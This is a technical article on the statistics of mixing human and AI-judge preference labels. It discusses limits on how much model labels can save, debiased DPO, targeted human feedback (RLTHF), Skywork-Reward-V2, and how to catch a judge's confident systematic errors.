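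Averaging the corrected figure with the plain human one gives a slightly more precise estimate. At 24% disagreement, the best weight is about one half, which gives an estimate of 55.5% with a standard error of 1.9 points. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 670 of them.

### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can beat this weighted average if the labels are binary and the researcher chooses the pairs for human labelling at random. Even with unlimited model labels, the human labels are worth at most

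$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their number, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and model labels. When each kind of label favours A half the time, $\rho$ is twice the agreement rate minus 1, which gives these limits:

| Agreement between judge and people | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|
| 65% | 549 |
| 75% | 667 |
| 85% | 980 |
| 90% | 1,389 |
| 95% | 2,632 |

Prompted judges usually agree with people on 65% to 80% of preference pairs, so their labels would increase the effective number of human labels by 10% to 56%. The gain is limited partly because human labels are inconsistent. If two people agree on only 75% of pairs, replacing the judge's labels with a second person's would increase the effective number by no more than a third.

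According to the main theorem, model labels can at most double the value of the human labels if the judge's agreement with the true labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's true score. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge flags all 100 wrong answers but also 100 correct ones, the judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time. But half of the answers it flags are correct, and model labels can multiply the value of the human labels by at most 1.8.

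The condition often fails when researchers compare two policies. In the example above, the judge's agreement is 76% and policy A's win rate is only 55%, so the factor of two is not a strict limit. The correlation between the judge's labels and human labels still strictly limits the gain. Near a 50% win rate, the judge would have to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs to double the value of the human labels.

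Dorner and colleagues also calculated the limit for real evaluations. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the limit stayed below two for all six models. On multiple-choice questions, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of firm verdicts helped somewhat. Model judges can save more human labels when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised judge.

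Without a correction, even a judge that is usually right can rank models wrongly. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10, so it could reverse a true difference of almost 20. Dorner and colleagues show how this can happen when a weaker model grades stronger ones against its own answers. The judge marks a stronger model wrong on every question that the stronger model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

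Some researchers instead correct for how often the judge agrees with people on each outcome. Suppose it picks A on 80% of the pairs where people prefer A, and B on 80% of those where people prefer B. If A's true win rate is 70%, the judge will report $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$, and researchers can work backwards to recover the 70%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this takes many more human labels as the two agreement rates approach 50%. Rates measured on one model's responses also may not hold for another's (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Preference leakage would cause this problem, so comparing a policy trained on human labels with one trained on model labels requires human judgments of responses from both.

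### Putting the correction into the training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to DPO. Let $\ell(z)$ be the DPO loss on a pair under label $z$. Their debiased DPO (DDPO) minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(\hat z_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big[\ell(z_i) - \ell(\hat z_i)\big]$$

The first term is ordinary DPO on the model labels. The second is zero where the human and model labels match. Where they differ, it replaces the model label's loss with the human label's. Suppose people always prefer response A on some type of pair, but the model prefers it only 60% of the time. The first term averages $0.6\,\ell(A) + 0.4\,\ell(B)$, the second adds $0.4\,[\ell(A) - \ell(B)]$, and the sum is $\ell(A)$, the loss for a fully human-labelled dataset.

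The weight $w_i$ is needed when the responses in the two sets come from different models. It is the probability of both responses under the model that generated the large set, divided by their probability under the model that generated the human-labelled set. This ratio can become extreme for long responses. If each of 100 tokens is 5% more likely under one model than the other, the whole response is about 130 times more likely.

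Xia and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The part that depends on human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $n$ is the number of human labels and $\nu$ is the rate at which model labels disagree with them. At 10% disagreement, this seems to make 1,000 human labels as useful as 10,000 would be on their own, but the bound leaves out constant factors. At the start of training, an ordinary human label produces a gradient of size 0.5 on the difference between the two scores. In the correction, a disagreement produces a gradient of size 1 and an agreement produces none. The average squared gradient is therefore 0.25 for human labels alone and $\nu$ for the correction. By this rough measure, 1,000 labels at 10% disagreement are as useful as about 2,500 on their own, and above 25% disagreement the correction is noisier than training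 on the human labels alone.

### Tests of debiased training

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues took datasets with trusted labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate AI feedback, and restored the true labels on a random fifth of the pairs. They compared DDPO with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on all the true labels. In a further dialogue test, a small Qwen3 model gave the cheap labels and a much larger one stood in for people. The two models agreed on 62% of pairs. The table gives win rates for low-temperature sampling where the researchers tested more than one setting:

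| Task | Mixed labels | DDPO | All true labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue, small model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

DDPO clearly beat the simple mix every time. The last row is the most relevant to real AI feedback, because the other rows use random flips, which contain none of the systematic bias that the method is meant to remove. DDPO closed less of the gap in the last row, although the error rate was about the same. The responses and the evaluator also differed, so the type of error may not be the only reason.

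Xia and colleagues left out the most important comparison, a policy trained on the human-labelled fifth alone. With disagreement near 40%, the rough calculation above suggests that such a policy might have done as well as DDPO. If so, the poor result of the mix would show only that bad labels dilute good ones.

Their second method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), does not assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. During training, the policy writes new responses and the judge estimates how often people would prefer them to the reference model's. The human-labelled pairs then correct that estimate, with more weight on responses the current policy is likely to write. In theory, small errors in the judge's preferences and in the weights affect the result mainly through their product, so errors of 10% and 20% would contribute about 2%. The proof that DIPO beats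 training on human labels alone assumes that the judge's preferences converge to people's, so it does not cover a judge with a lasting bias.

On summaries with low-temperature sampling, DIPO won 71.7% of comparisons, compared with 66.2% for the same kind of training on mixed labels and 85.3% with all true labels. A simpler offline method without the correction reached 73.1%. A version of DIPO that gave the human labels extra weight reached 77.6%, and this weighting helped in every setting the researchers tested. Models supplied the "human" labels and judged the comparisons in these summary experiments, so the results show how well a worse labeller can approximate a better one but give no direct evidence about people.

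### Sending the difficult pairs to people

The methods so far choose the pairs for human labelling at random. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that are probably wrong and ask people about those. The name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, and the process has six steps:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and sort the pairs by how much higher it scores the chosen response than the rejected one.
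3. Where the reward model strongly contradicts GPT-4o's label, they reverse the label without asking anyone.
4. People label the pairs just above these, where the reward model disagrees less strongly or has no clear preference.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, which the researchers repeat several times to give them more weight, and on the model labels that look most reliable. Many uncertain pairs drop out.
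6. After several rounds on a random quarter of the dataset, the final reward model relabels everything, and a policy trains on the result with DPO.

On HH-RLHF, reward model accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the dataset. On TL;DR, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large as with randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged the policies against a model without preference training:

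| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Surprisingly, RLTHF beats the human labels it learned from. Xu and colleagues suggest that dropping uncertain pairs removed noise from the human labels too. Relabelling may also have helped, since a reward model smooths out individual mistakes. Training a reward model on all the human labels and using it to relabel the dataset would show how much of the advantage comes from relabelling.

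The accuracy on HH-RLHF is also surprisingly high. Le and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human labels from the helpfulness part of that dataset, matched only 72.6% of held-out labels. The human labels Xu and colleagues used as the standard were probably much more consistent than the original crowdworkers' choices, and less consistent annotators might have to label more than 6% of the pairs.

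### Why targeting alone is not enough

Both Lee and colleagues and Banerjee and colleagues found no benefit from simply mixing human and model data. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that choosing better pairs for people would not have been enough to change this. The table shows reward model accuracy after five rounds in a smaller version of their experiment:

| Method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
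| Starting reward model | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without extra weight or filtering | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted labels added less than a point until the researchers also gave them more weight and removed doubtful model labels. By the fifth round, people had labelled 20% of the pairs in the quarter of the data used for training. Each human label counted four times, so human labels made up at least half of the reward model's training examples. The 6% figure is a good measure of the method's cost, but it greatly understates the influence of the human labels.

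Replacing wrong model labels with human ones explains only part of the gain. GPT-4o was wrong on about 25% of HH-RLHF pairs. If every human label had fallen on a mistake, labelling 6% of the pairs would have reduced the error rate to about 19%, but the final reward model was wrong on only about 10%. The rest of the improvement must come from the reward model applying what it learned from the human labels to similar pairs. Mixing human and model labels at random makes this harder, because many of the remaining model labels contradict the human ones.

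In Banerjee and colleagues' mixes, the problem was instead that the human labels covered different prompts and responses from the synthetic labels, so they could not show where the synthetic labels were wrong. The human labels were not simply outnumbered, since they made up over 40% of the pairs in one mix.

### Human labels as a guide for other models

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human labels mainly to guide the models that did the labelling. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million for training. People worked only on the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs, so the number they checked was at most about 4% of the size of the final dataset. It was probably far smaller, since models labelled many of the pairs in that stage.

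The first stage began with the 80,000 pairs of the earlier Skywork mix and ran for eight rounds. In each round, the team trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on human-verified ones. They then searched a pool of public preference pairs with unverified labels for pairs similar to those the reward model had ranked wrongly or with little confidence. They retrieved eight pairs for each wrong ranking, four for a correct ranking with 60% confidence, and one for a correct ranking with 90% confidence. A group of language models relabelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Lee and colleagues had found that fixed examples often made a judge worse, but examples chosen for their similarity to each pair may be more useful.

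The annotators also worked more carefully than most. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. In the second stage, reward models from the first stage and other language models filtered and relabelled the remaining data without any human work.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. The team's earlier 8-billion-parameter model averaged 69.1%, and the best earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On a benchmark of real human preferences, the new model scored 70.6%, compared with 62.2% for the team's earlier model and 67.7% for GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge. The new model also used a different base model and far more data than the earlier one, so these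 figures do not isolate the effect of human guidance. Liu and colleagues report that further tests support the importance of the human labels, the guided model labels and the strict instructions.

### Mistakes that look reliable

Routing catches a wrong label only if the reward model flags it as suspicious. If GPT-4o consistently labels longer responses as better, the reward model will confirm those labels with high confidence, and routing will never send those pairs to a person. Xu and colleagues check for such problems by asking people about less than 0.1% of the data, taken from the most confident labels. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 labels, which is enough to show that GPT-4o had misunderstood the task but too few to measure a bias that affects a few percent of pairs.

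A developer can guard against this by using some of the human labels on pairs that look easy. Suppose a model has labelled 10,000 pairs and is wrong on half of the 3,000 that look hardest and 7% of the other 7,000. With 600 human labels, the developer would find about 120 mistakes by sampling at random, 300 by labelling only hard pairs, and 214 by labelling 400 hard pairs and 200 easy ones. Labelling only hard pairs would leave the error rate on the easy ones unknown. The mixed sample allows an estimate of the overall error rate, because the developer knows how many pairs each label represents (7.5 for a hard pair and 35 for an easy one). The standard error of that estimate is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a random sample.
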